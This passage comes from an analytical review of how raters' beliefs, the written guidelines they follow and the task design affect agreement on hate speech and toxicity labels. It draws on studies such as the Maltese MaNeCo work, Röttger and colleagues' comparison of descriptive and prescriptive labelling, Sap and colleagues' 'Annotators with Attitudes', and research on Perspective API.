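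Assimakopoulos and colleagues did not expect any scheme to remove all disagreement. Under an article about a Nigerian rape victim who was trying to bring one of her children to Malta, a commenter urged the authorities to "allow this woman to unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The commenter may have wanted the daughter brought to Malta or the mother sent back. The swan comment poses a different problem, because its writer approves of marrying for love but disapproves of some of the people who do.

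### From the pilot to the full corpus

The team designed the scheme for the Maltese Newspaper Comments corpus (MaNeCo), which holds more than 2.5 million comments posted on the *Times of Malta* website between April 2008 and January 2017. The comments are in English, Maltese or a mixture of the two, and include about 380,000 that the newspaper's moderators deleted.

For her thesis, Vella Muskat applied a revised version of the scheme to comments from this corpus. She hired six students and split them into two groups of three. One group labelled the first batch of comments with the layered questions, while the other used the yes-or-no label. The groups swapped methods for a second batch.

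| Fleiss' kappa for hate speech | Raters per scheme | Yes-or-no label | Layered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 pilot | 12 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Thesis, first batch | 3 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Thesis, second batch | 3 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The layered questions did better each time, but by a smaller margin than in the pilot and from a much lower baseline. Vella Muskat suspects fatigue in the second batch. The work took more than a year and a half, and one rater stopped for a time because the comments were affecting their mental health. Fatigue probably doesn't explain everything, since agreement on which comments were discriminatory was 0.43, against 0.42 in the first batch. The raters judged whether a comment was hostile to migrants more reliably than whether it was hate speech.

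That line depended heavily on the word "suggestion", which proved too broad. Two of the comments labelled as hate speech only urged the Maltese to protest or to "wake up". Vella Muskat concluded that her hate speech collection contained very harsh discrimination but not necessarily anything a court would punish. She also argued that any proposal to deport asylum seekers belongs at least at Cortese's third step, because of the cruelty it implies. A reader who regards deportation as ordinary law enforcement would put it lower, so the analyst's own views still affect how she interprets the answers.

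She resorted to a majority vote to build the collection, keeping 116 comments that at least two of the three raters in the first group had marked as hate speech using the layered questions. She left out the second group's labels because its members agreed too little. She had chosen raters of similar age and education so that schooling could not explain their disagreements, and she left a more varied panel to future work. Low agreement among such similar people suggests that it can occur without demographic differences, though the students may have disagreed about migration.

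In Cyprus, Baider and Gregoriou (2024), in *Annotating linguistic features of extreme narratives*, returned to the C.O.N.T.A.C.T. data with questions closer to van Dijk's ideological square. Raters identified the in-group and the out-group in each comment, and marked whether it presented "us" as superior or "them" as a threat. They labelled 149 Greek comments, plus 101 in English from another project, chosen because they concerned LGBTQI+ topics. Each set had four raters, and the design included members of the LGBTQI+ community to explore whether belonging to the targeted group changed the labels. This comes closer to testing the effect of a rater's position than the Maltese pilot did, but four raters are too few to separate a group's reading from one person's habits. The results are also hard to interpret, because Baider and Gregoriou list "incitement to violence" and "intolerance" both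 among the labels that raters applied consistently and among those they did not.

More recent work on labelling has moved in a similar direction, though often from other theories. *Covert hate speech analysed automatically* (2025) shares CDA's interest in "we" and "they". It tests two software packages on comments about Ukrainians and recommends more labelling by hand. *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) applies Aristotle's categories of persuasion to both hateful comments about Jews and the replies that oppose them. Raters for the Persian dataset *ParsHate* (2026) mark whether hate is explicit or implicit and highlight the shortest stretch of text that justifies the label. Highlighting would have helped in Malta, because it can show whether two raters who gave the same label were reacting to the same words.

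*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets based on Max Weber's sociology, instead recommends that dataset makers examine and document their own value judgements. It also links the choice of raters to the purpose of the instructions, with small, selected groups suited to applying one fixed definition and more diverse crowds to recording how people differ. The Maltese researchers wanted a dataset that applied one fixed definition, and tried to keep raters' attitudes out of the labels. Testing CDA's account of reading requires a dataset that records how raters differ, along with what they believe.

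## Hate speech labelled with and without written rules

The Maltese researchers raised agreement a little by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. If raters disagree mainly because nobody has told them what to look for, detailed written rules should raise agreement much more, and in an experiment with British raters they did. It is harder to establish whether such rules remove the influence of the raters' positions or replace it with the influence of the rule writers' positions.

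### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling asks raters for their own view, so the labels resemble answers to a very detailed survey. A sociologist who studies what people find hateful needs labels of this kind. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to apply someone else's written rule, whether or not they agree with it, and a platform needs these labels to train a model to enforce its content policy.

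Two descriptive labels may differ because the raters hold different beliefs, though a mistake is hard to rule out. When two prescriptive labels differ, either a rater has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers choose neither approach, and instead give raters a short definition containing words such as "intent" and leave them to work out the rest. The resulting labels neither record the range of raters' beliefs nor reflect one belief applied consistently.

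Röttger and colleagues took 200 Twitter posts from an older hate speech dataset, choosing only posts on which the three original raters had split two to one. The majority had chosen "hateful" for half of the posts and "not hateful" for the other half. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled all 200 posts as hateful or not.

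| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 74% is only slightly above the roughly 67% expected by chance. With detailed criteria, most of the disagreement disappeared, even though the researchers had picked posts that people were likely to disagree about. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation and limits how much CDA can account for. The positions held by the 20 raters in the prescriptive group can have affected only a small share of their labels.

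The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, with a definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. Its members agreed with each other no more than the descriptive group's did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. This suggests that people did not disagree mainly because some had a legal meaning in mind and others an everyday one, since the definition should have reduced that kind of disagreement. Detailed criteria do more than a definition because they also decide many of the doubtful cases in advance. The comparison with the prescriptive group is imperfect, because only that group's instructions asked raters to be objective and set their own feelings aside.

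The remaining 6% of disagreement could have come from one dissenter on each of 126 posts or from ten-to-ten splits on 24 posts, with all other posts labelled unanimously. Scattered dissent would suggest slips, whereas two stable camps of ten would suggest that raters' positions still affected their labels where the criteria left room for interpretation. Röttger and colleagues recorded the raters' gender but not their beliefs, so their data cannot test whether people with opposed views label alike under the same rules. Few other datasets could test this. In its survey of hate speech datasets, *Web(er) of Hate* found only three that reported raters' political leanings.

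### Where rules achieve less

Not all recent projects with written guidelines have reached such high agreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a premise unstated, as the housing comment does. Three raters started at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.018, barely better than chance. They reached 0.454 after the researchers revised the guidelines, made the raters write out the missing premises and restricted which implicit content counted. Agreement rose most with the restriction, so part of the improvement came from narrowing the task.

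The same rules can also produce different levels of agreement in different countries. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, gave mainly prescriptive guidelines to three raters each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, who judged whether YouTube comments referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Alpha for the final label was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. In Nigeria, 306 of the 1,623 comments about gender had no majority label for attitude, compared with 14 of 1,470 in India. One rater might take a phrase such as "man must hustle" as a description and another as a stereotype. But each panel labelled comments from its own country, so the Nigerian comments may have been more ambiguous.

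In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two raters applied finished guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a safe set but disagreed 163 times over posts in a moderated set. Most disagreements across the project concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content, and a third person settled nearly all of them. Rules seem to work best when a text clearly falls inside or outside them, which is often not true of posts like the housing comment.

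### Agreement on whose terms

From a CDA point of view, even perfect agreement would not show that a rule was neutral. Suppose one rule classifies a comment as hate speech if it implies that people of a certain origin receive benefits they don't deserve, and another requires an insult or a call for harm. Raters who applied the first rule would probably all flag the housing comment, and raters who applied the second would all pass it. Kappa could be equally high in both cases, which would show that the rules were clear, but the comment's label would depend on whom the team had hired to write the rule.

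Röttger and colleagues accept much of this. They write that anyone who drafts guidelines has to decide which belief to encode, and that the process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. But they add that people can read a written rule, criticise it and demand a different one, which they cannot do with assumptions that raters never state. This is a good answer to a CDA critic, whose main worry is assumptions that nobody notices. It is weaker when companies keep their instructions private, or when the rule's wording rests on assumptions that its writers take for granted.

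The choice of definition can affect ratings of media bias, a different but related judgement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles using randomly assigned definitions. Ratings averaged 3.77 on a six-point scale when the definition of linguistic bias concerned slanted word choice, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same definition made little difference, and the estimated effects of raters' political orientation were below a tenth of a point.

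This result counts against a threshold difference but not against a reading difference, because the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If conservatives saw more bias in left-wing articles and liberals saw more in right-wing ones, the two tendencies could cancel out in an average. The result therefore may not show that the author of a rule matters more than the politics of the people who apply it. People also still disagreed a lot when they rated the same article under the same definition, with an alpha of 0.39.

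How clear a rule appears depends on who reads it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose measuring a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases. If raters give plain yes-or-no answers and x is the share who say that the rule permits a case, the score for that case is

4x(1 − x)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Suppose nine out of ten tenants on a waiting list say that a rule against "demeaning" migrants permits the housing comment. The score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If half the panel instead comes from refugee families, and only one in ten of them says that the rule permits it, x falls to 0.5 and the score rises to 1. The wording of the rule hasn't changed. A team that tests its guidelines on a few like-minded colleagues may conclude that they are clear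 and discover otherwise only when it hires other people. Raters who apply written safety policies to chatbots also have to interpret them.

Even the layout of the task has some effect on labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of 3,000 tweets that an earlier team had collected with five versions of the same task. The share of tweets that raters labelled offensive or hateful typically varied by about three percentage points between versions. The share varied by nearly six points for language models, which received identical definitions in 12 layouts.

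### Instructions that workers cannot refuse

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied how written rules reach the people who must follow them. "Dispositif" is Michel Foucault's word for a network of discourses, practices and objects through which power operates. Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from an outsourcing company in Argentina and three online platforms operating in Venezuela, and analysed them with CDA. They also conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients.

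Many of the hate speech tasks on one platform relied on the groups that United States law protects. Gonzalo, a worker there, told Miceli and Posada that the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. If he labelled it by his own reading, the client would mark his work as wrong. In another task, the instructions excluded from "racist" content a type of image that the researchers considered clearly antisemitic. In both cases, the label followed the rule rather than the reading of someone who had reason to see hostility.

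The workers had little room to object. Their instructions warned that people who gave inaccurate answers would lose access to the task and their pay. Platforms checked accuracy by repeating items and by comparing answers with existing labels and, according to workers, with other workers' answers. Some workers wrote guides to help one another stay close to the majority. The Venezuelans earned about 20 dollars a week on average, far more than the local minimum wage, and one woman with diabetes relied on a platform for her only income. The Argentine company held meetings for what one analyst called "criteria alignment", to make sure everyone thought the same way.

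Under these conditions, high agreement is poor evidence that workers interpret a text the same way. Van Dijk's theory of context implies that a worker may see contempt in a post and still choose the label that keeps their account open. Agreement would then rise even though workers interpret the post as they did before.

Miceli and Posada did not compare the labels workers gave with the ones they would have given freely, so their study can't show how often this happens. They found the platform workers through online groups and personal contacts, and many of the tasks used pictures of roads, faces or documents. Some instructions serve an obvious practical purpose, such as teaching a driverless car to recognise a police vehicle. The study's evidence is strongest on who decides what counts as a correct answer. Most clients set the categories, and workers who noticed problems with the categories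 usually had no way to report them.

### Whether every reading deserves equal weight

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that descriptive labelling is a mistake when the subject is racism or sexism, though recording everyone's view may seem fairer than using rules that impose a position. If all views are valid, someone who sees nothing wrong with a racist stereotype is as right as someone who recognises it.

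Cercas Curry and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between offence and hate. Offence is a personal reaction that only the person who feels it can report. Whether a statement is racist or sexist depends, in their view, on whether it contains a stereotype that exists in the society where it was made. Researchers can observe and catalogue such stereotypes, so a label of racism or sexism can be correct or incorrect. "Women need to be protected" expresses a stereotype even if no reader takes offence. They therefore recommend asking about hate and offence separately.

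They don't expect long guidelines to solve the problem either, because no document can replace a lifetime of experience. They recommend recruiting raters with relevant experience and letting others say when they lack it. They argue that if a few people who recognise misogyny disagree with a majority who don't, a dataset builder should not treat the two answers as equal.

CDA is compatible with much of this. Van Dijk and his colleagues openly side with people subjected to abuses of power, and the claim that readings depend on position doesn't imply that all readings are equally good. One can predict that the tenant and the refugees' son will label the housing comment differently and still hold that the son has understood it better. Cercas Curry and colleagues would also expect the two to differ, but would attribute the difference partly to the son's greater ability to recognise the stereotype.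 The labels alone are not enough to choose between that explanation and one based on ideology.

A society's norms are hard to determine when its members disagree about them. Cercas Curry and colleagues admit that norms are fuzzy at the edges and that researchers may not know which experiences qualify someone to judge. People who belong to the same targeted group don't necessarily agree either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06 for one against Black people. The panels were very small and recruited through networks for AI researchers, and reclaimed slurs are an especially hard case because their meaning depends on who is speaking. Still, having members of the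 targeted group label the posts did not produce a single answer to record.

Experience may also influence a label only when the task brings it to mind. For *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people to label posts about migration, minority religion, or gender and sexuality. Half of them had direct experience of the topic they labelled. Overall, the harm ratings of people with and without this experience did not differ significantly. Before the task, a chatbot asked 60 of the participants about their own lives and turned their answers into a short personal account. But these 60 rated the posts as more harmful than the other participants did (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another slightly less (an alpha of 0.07 against 0.11).

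In a subsample of 24 participants, 51% of the explanations written after such a conversation drew on the rater's experience, group or familiarity with similar rhetoric, compared with 21% of the other explanations. This fits Fairclough's idea that reading activates only some of what a person knows. It also suggests that detailed rules can produce such high agreement because they direct raters' attention to the criteria and away from their own lives. However, the researchers designed the 30 posts so that experience would matter, and some participants may have guessed that the study expected them to find more harm.

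### The same rater two weeks later

Differences between groups cannot explain why one person labels the same post differently on two occasions. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) gave German speakers who were fluent in English a short definition of hate speech and two examples, then asked them to label 96 texts as hateful or not. The same people labelled the texts again at least two weeks later. The 22 raters who passed all the attention checks repeated their earlier answer 74.5% of the time (kappa = 0.49), with individual rates ranging from 20% to 92%. Half the texts were switched between German and English the second time, but this did not make the raters less consistent.

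Two different raters agreed 64.2% of the time. Comparing the figures gives a rough limit on what position could explain. Suppose one rater flags a text with probability p and another with probability q, and that each answer is a fresh draw. Then, on average,

disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself = (p − q)²

Here the difference is 35.8% − 25.5%, or about 10 percentage points. Lasting differences between raters, whether in ideology, temperament or strictness, account for those 10 points. The other 25 or so points would remain even if every rater had the same position. The estimate applies to these texts and this brief definition, and better instructions might make people more consistent. In an earlier study of abusive language that Abercrombie and colleagues cite, closely supervised experts agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89.

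Most of these attentive raters fairly often changed their answers to repeated items, which the platforms in Miceli and Posada's study treated as spam. The panel's majority label was steadier, staying the same for 88.4% of the texts, because individual changes partly cancel out. Yet it matched the dataset's original label for only 71.7% of the texts, even though the two original labellers had agreed almost perfectly.

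## Anti-Black posts and African American English: raters' beliefs measured directly

The experiments by Röttger, Abercrombie and their colleagues measured how much raters disagreed and how much of that disagreement lasted, but not what the raters believed. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) gave people in the United States questionnaires about race, free speech, tradition and language, and compared their answers with their ratings of online posts.

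The study used three kinds of post: those expressing prejudice against Black people, those in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them), and those containing swearing that referred to no social group. Raters who are merely strict should give higher ratings to all three kinds.

### Fifteen posts and 641 raters

In the first study, 641 Mechanical Turk workers each rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. About 85% of the workers were white and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. The workers received no definition of racism or offensiveness. They rated how racist each post was, how offensive it seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone. The researchers averaged the two offensiveness ratings.

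None of the five anti-Black posts contains a slur. One reads, "I don't get government benefits just for being white." Like the invented housing comment, it is a complaint about who gets what, and readers have to infer the claim that Black people receive benefits for being Black. Another poster asks why there is no white history month, and a third says that avoiding Black doctors is "just my preference". All five posts count as implicit discrimination, although one, a joke about catching AIDS in Africa, is not subtle.

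After rating the posts, the workers filled in seven attitude scales. The psychologist John McConahay published the scale for racist beliefs in 1986. Two of its five statements are that discrimination against minorities is no longer a problem and that minorities have gained more economically than they deserve. "Language purism" is the belief that there is one correct way to use English. The table gives the correlations between raters' characteristics and their average rating for each kind of post. A negative figure means that people who scored higher on the scale gave lower ratings, and a dash means no significant link.

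| Rater's characteristic | Anti-Black posts, rated for racism | Dialect posts, rated for racism | Swearing, rated for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | 0.089 | – |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.528 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.467 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | 0.076 (borderline) | 0.171 |
| Altruism | 0.441 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.286 | – | – |
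| Traditionalism | −0.237 | – | 0.252 |
| Language purism | −0.167 | – | 0.106 |

As van Dijk's account implies, raters' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts better than their race or gender did, and better than anything else the researchers measured. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, but only about 80 raters were Black, too few to rule out a small difference. Black raters did find the posts slightly more offensive (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5). Women gave higher racism ratings than men by about a third of a standard deviation, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.17.

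His account also implies that a group's effect should shrink once we know its members' beliefs. Sap and colleagues analysed each characteristic separately, but their correlations allow a rough check for political leaning, which correlated with racist beliefs at 0.703. A partial correlation estimates how strongly politics would predict the ratings among people with the same score for racist beliefs:

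(−0.441 + 0.574 × 0.703) / √((1 − 0.574²)(1 − 0.703²)) ≈ −0.06

Among people with similar racist beliefs, political leaning barely predicts the ratings. Among people with the same politics, racist beliefs still correlate with the ratings at about −0.41. This calculation assumes that the relationships are linear and that the three correlations describe the same people. Political leaning is also a crude measure of belief rather than a demographic category, so the result mainly suggests that a questionnaire about the topic of the posts predicts ratings better than a left-right scale does.

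The questionnaire overlaps with the posts, since someone who agrees that minorities have gained more than they deserve has already accepted the insinuation in the post about government benefits. But the questionnaire's statements are about society, not whether a text is racist, so it doesn't simply repeat the labelling task.

Participants rated five posts before answering the questionnaire, so those who had just called the posts harmless may have adjusted their answers to match. The recruitment notices encouraged people of colour and conservatives to take part, and emphasised free speech in some rounds and hate speech in others, which may have attracted people with unusually strong views. The findings are also correlations, so something else, such as education or social circle, could have influenced both beliefs and ratings.

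### From averages to single labels

The second study was closer to how teams usually build a dataset. In it, 173 people gave 3,171 ratings of 571 posts from two existing collections. The researchers aimed for six raters per post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people. To save time, they asked only one question from each attitude scale. The 113 anti-Black posts could now contain swearing or slurs.

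Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings (coefficient −0.185), and those who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful gave higher ones (0.154). Race, gender and political leaning had no significant effect on the ratings of these posts. The researchers' mixed-effects model allowed for some raters being stricter than others, but not for some posts being worse than others. They gave each post a similar mix of raters, which should have limited the effect of that omission.

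The earlier figure, −0.574, is a correlation and the later one, −0.185, is a regression coefficient, so comparing them doesn't show that the effect of racist beliefs shrank to a third of its earlier size. A correlation has no units and always falls between −1 and 1. A regression coefficient is the predicted change in the rating for each one-unit change in belief, so its size depends on the units. If belief and rating were both measured in points on a five-point scale, −0.185 would mean that someone at the top of the belief scale gives a rating 0.74 points lower than someone at the bottom. The two studies also used different posts, and a single question measures a belief less reliably than five do.

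The first figure overstates how much beliefs explain in a single label, because it describes each rater's average over five posts. Accidents such as misreading a post or clicking carelessly partly cancel out in an average, leaving the lasting tendency that beliefs can predict. Weigel and Newman (1976), in *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, found the same pattern in a field experiment on the environment. Over eight months, they gave 44 residents of a town various opportunities to act in environmentally friendly ways. The residents' attitudes correlated with single actions at 0.29 on average, but with a combined index of those actions at 0.62.

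We can estimate how much averaging matters for the ratings. Suppose a belief correlates at r with the rating of any single post, and the same people's ratings of two different posts correlate at c. The correlation between the belief and the average rating of k posts is then

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If we assume c is 0.3, the square root for five posts is about 1.5, and the correlation of −0.574 would correspond to about −0.38 for a single post. The share of the variation that the belief accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, would fall from 33% to about 14%. The first study also contained fewer borderline cases than an ordinary dataset, because the researchers picked posts that three trained students unanimously assigned to one kind.

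The share is even smaller when the ratings cover many different posts. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed the data from the second study and found that all the raters' recorded characteristics, including their attitudes, explained 4.5% of the variance in individual toxicity ratings. Adding the differences between texts raised this to 61%. The texts therefore accounted for about 57% of the variance, and the raters' characteristics for roughly a tenth of the variance that the texts did not explain.

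This estimate probably understates the role of beliefs, because Hu and Collier's model gave each characteristic the same effect on every post. If conservatives rate one kind of post lower and another kind higher, the differences partly cancel out in such a model. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) includes the same ratings in a larger reanalysis of disagreement between groups of raters.

### Where the direction reverses

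*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2019 study, also led by Sap, in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by toxicity classifiers trained on widely used datasets. Raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. The words hadn't changed, but the raters had a better idea of who was speaking, which van Dijk counts as part of context.

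*Annotators with Attitudes* also examined which raters judge the dialect harshly. In the first study, raters with more racist beliefs found the dialect posts only very slightly more racist, and no rater characteristic predicted how offensive they found the posts. The effects were clearer in the second study, where conservatives rated dialect posts as more racist (a coefficient of 0.206) and more offensive (0.143). The largest coefficient, 0.465, was for conservatives' racism ratings of posts containing a form of the slur against Black people that some Black speakers have reclaimed. But the dialect posts in this study could also contain swearing or other slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to those.

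The researchers tested swearing on its own only in the first study. Traditionalists, conservatives and language purists all found it more offensive than other raters did. None of the attitudes predicted whether raters found it racist.

Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals towards anti-Black posts but harsher towards African American English and swearing. This reversal is the clearest sign of a reading difference in these data, but the evidence for its two halves is uneven. Conservatism was significantly associated with lower ratings of anti-Black posts only in the first study, and with higher ratings of dialect posts only in the second. The strongest evidence of a reversal within a single study involves swearing. Among 641 raters, conservatism correlated at −0.374 with how offensive they found anti-Black posts and at 0.171 with how offensive they found swearing, and neither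 correlation is likely to be due to chance.

Results on attitudes to free speech support the same conclusion. People who think that others should be allowed to say offensive things found anti-Black posts less racist in the first study, but dialect posts *more* racist in the second (0.217). A general tolerance of offensive speech can't explain the second result, since it might be expected to make people flag less of everything.

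These results only partly match the prediction that the gap between raters depends on whom a text attacks. Neither the dialect posts nor the swearing posts were chosen for attacking a group, so the harsher ratings do not necessarily mean that conservatives sided with a target. A better test would add posts expressing contempt for conservatives or white people.

Sap and colleagues suggest instead that raters associated the dialect with Black speakers, and that some people regard any reference to race as racist. CDA similarly suggests that readers who have come to see one variety of English as simply correct may hear another as rude. Neither explanation fits all the results. The researchers expected white raters to find the dialect more toxic than Black raters did, but the two groups gave it similar ratings. In an exploratory comparison, white raters and liberal raters found the dialect posts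 more racist than the swearing posts, while Black raters and conservative raters did not.

Dialect may also affect the reward models used to train chatbots. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of replies from a benchmark and then on machine translations of those pairs into African American English. After translation, the models picked the benchmark's preferred reply four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. All 17 also scored the original replies higher than the translated ones.

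The translations may partly explain this, since speakers of the dialect had rated the software's output only moderately natural. When the researchers used pairs of texts written by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English and nine favoured the dialect. Mire and colleagues had no data on the raters' beliefs, so they could not test whether those beliefs caused the models' preferences.

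### Whose judgements Perspective API resembled

Sap and colleagues also asked whether a widely used classifier, Perspective API, scored posts more like some raters than others. Perspective API is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments.

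The researchers scored the 571 posts in October 2021. For each attitude, they split the raters into those above and below the average, then calculated how closely the scores correlated with each group's ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people with less racist beliefs. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

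For dialect posts, the scores followed the racism ratings of language purists and traditionalists more closely than those of other raters, and women's ratings more closely than men's. The difference between white and Black raters was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The researchers made 80 such comparisons, and 13 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about four if the comparisons were independent, so at least some of the differences are probably real. But the paper's most prominent result, on racist beliefs and anti-Black posts, was not among the 13.

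A less troubling explanation for that result is that people with few racist beliefs may have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts as very racist, leaving little variation for the scores to correlate with. Sap and colleagues conclude that Perspective underestimated the toxicity of these posts much as raters with racist beliefs did. A correlation cannot establish this, because it measures whether scores and ratings rise and fall together, not whether the scores are too low. The researchers describe the comparison as a pilot study.

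Nobody will be able to repeat it on the live service after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives that date as the last day of service and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. An exact repeat was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a record of the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic in one benchmark. They have archived scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers will still be able to study how the tool behaved.

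Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and reported that it flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs too often but missed implicit hate speech. Jigsaw did not document its raters' backgrounds or beliefs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the raters, their instructions or the selection of texts caused these errors.

The errors may also have affected language models. According to Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman, quoted in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. If a developer filters training data with a tool that over-flags a dialect, the model is trained on less of that dialect. Evaluating the model with the same tool is unlikely to reveal the loss.

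### Disagreement among the people a slur targets

Sap and colleagues found only small differences between Black and white raters. Black raters may still have disagreed with one another, which a group average would hide. Chance and colleagues asked members of targeted communities about reclaimed slurs and found the low agreement among them already described.

They selected 100 posts for each of three slurs and gave one set to six LGBTQIA+ raters, one to nine women and one to six Black raters. The raters decided whether each use was derogatory, what kind of reclamation it might involve and who it was aimed at. They also judged twice whether a moderation system should report the post, first imagining that the author belonged to the targeted group and then that the author did not.

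| Slur against | "Report" if the author is a member | "Report" if the author is an outsider | Agreement (alpha), member | Agreement (alpha), outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ people | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Women | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Black people | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The percentages are shares of all answers. The imagined author made a large difference, and raters wanted to report posts containing the slur against Black people more than twice as often when the imagined author was not Black. But raters still disagreed when the author was specified. For posts with this slur by outsiders, they agreed slightly less than expected by chance, though one might have expected them to object to almost all such uses. They agreed somewhat more about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha was still only 0.19 for this slur and 0.33 at most.

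The study had no raters from outside the targeted groups, so it can't show whether members of those groups agreed more or less than other people would have. With only six raters, one unusual person can change alpha considerably. Because the raters did not fill in attitude scales like those in Sap's studies, the results can't be used to separate the effects of ideology from those of experience, temperament or confusion about the questions.

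Interviews with seven of the raters suggest several causes of disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur against gay people because they saw it as belonging mainly to gay men. Another had grown up in Nigeria, where people around them used other slurs more often. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge rather than values. When a post said that women wanted a "lemonade moment", one rater took it as a reference to Beyoncé, while another did not understand it.

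Van Dijk's idea that people hold personal versions of their group's beliefs would fit these accounts, but it would also fit almost any disagreement. A stronger test would first measure raters' attitudes to reclamation, then use them to predict who would report a post.

Chance and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective, which has no information about who wrote a post. For each post, they calculated the gap between Perspective's score for attacks on identity and the share of raters who wanted the post reported. For the slur against Black people, the average gap was 0.42 when raters imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider, so the scores were much closer to raters' answers about outsiders. For the slur against women, the gap was slightly smaller when raters imagined a woman as the author (0.18 against 0.22). Perspective scored one post, a paraphrase of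 lyrics by the rapper Noname, much higher than the raters' answers would suggest.

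## Large toxicity datasets reanalysed in 2026

Sap and colleagues measured beliefs carefully, but in fairly small samples. Other teams have published datasets that record the characteristics of hundreds or thousands of raters, so researchers can look for similar patterns on a larger scale. Two teams did so in 2026. One found that hardly any rater characteristic predicts harm labels by itself. The other found that ethnicity and gender help to explain why ratings of the same text split into opposing groups.

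### Hundreds of possible effects in four datasets

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, fitted mixed-effects models to four English-language datasets: CTDP (a toxicity corpus collected by Kumar and colleagues in 2021), Measuring Hate Speech, POPQUORN and D3CODE. All four keep the individual ratings and details such as the rater's age, gender or education. D3CODE also records the rater's country and moral values.

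The researchers described each text with more than 300 features, including counts of slurs, emotional words, names of groups and expressions of doubt. They dropped features that largely duplicated each other, which left 113 for POPQUORN. They then estimated the effects of text features, rater characteristics, pairs of rater characteristics, and pairings of a rater characteristic with a text feature, of which only the last would be a reading difference.

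An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Under the model, the effect has a 90% probability of lying within that interval.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters after cleaning | Average raters per text | Rater characteristics that survived alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 262 | 8.7 | None |
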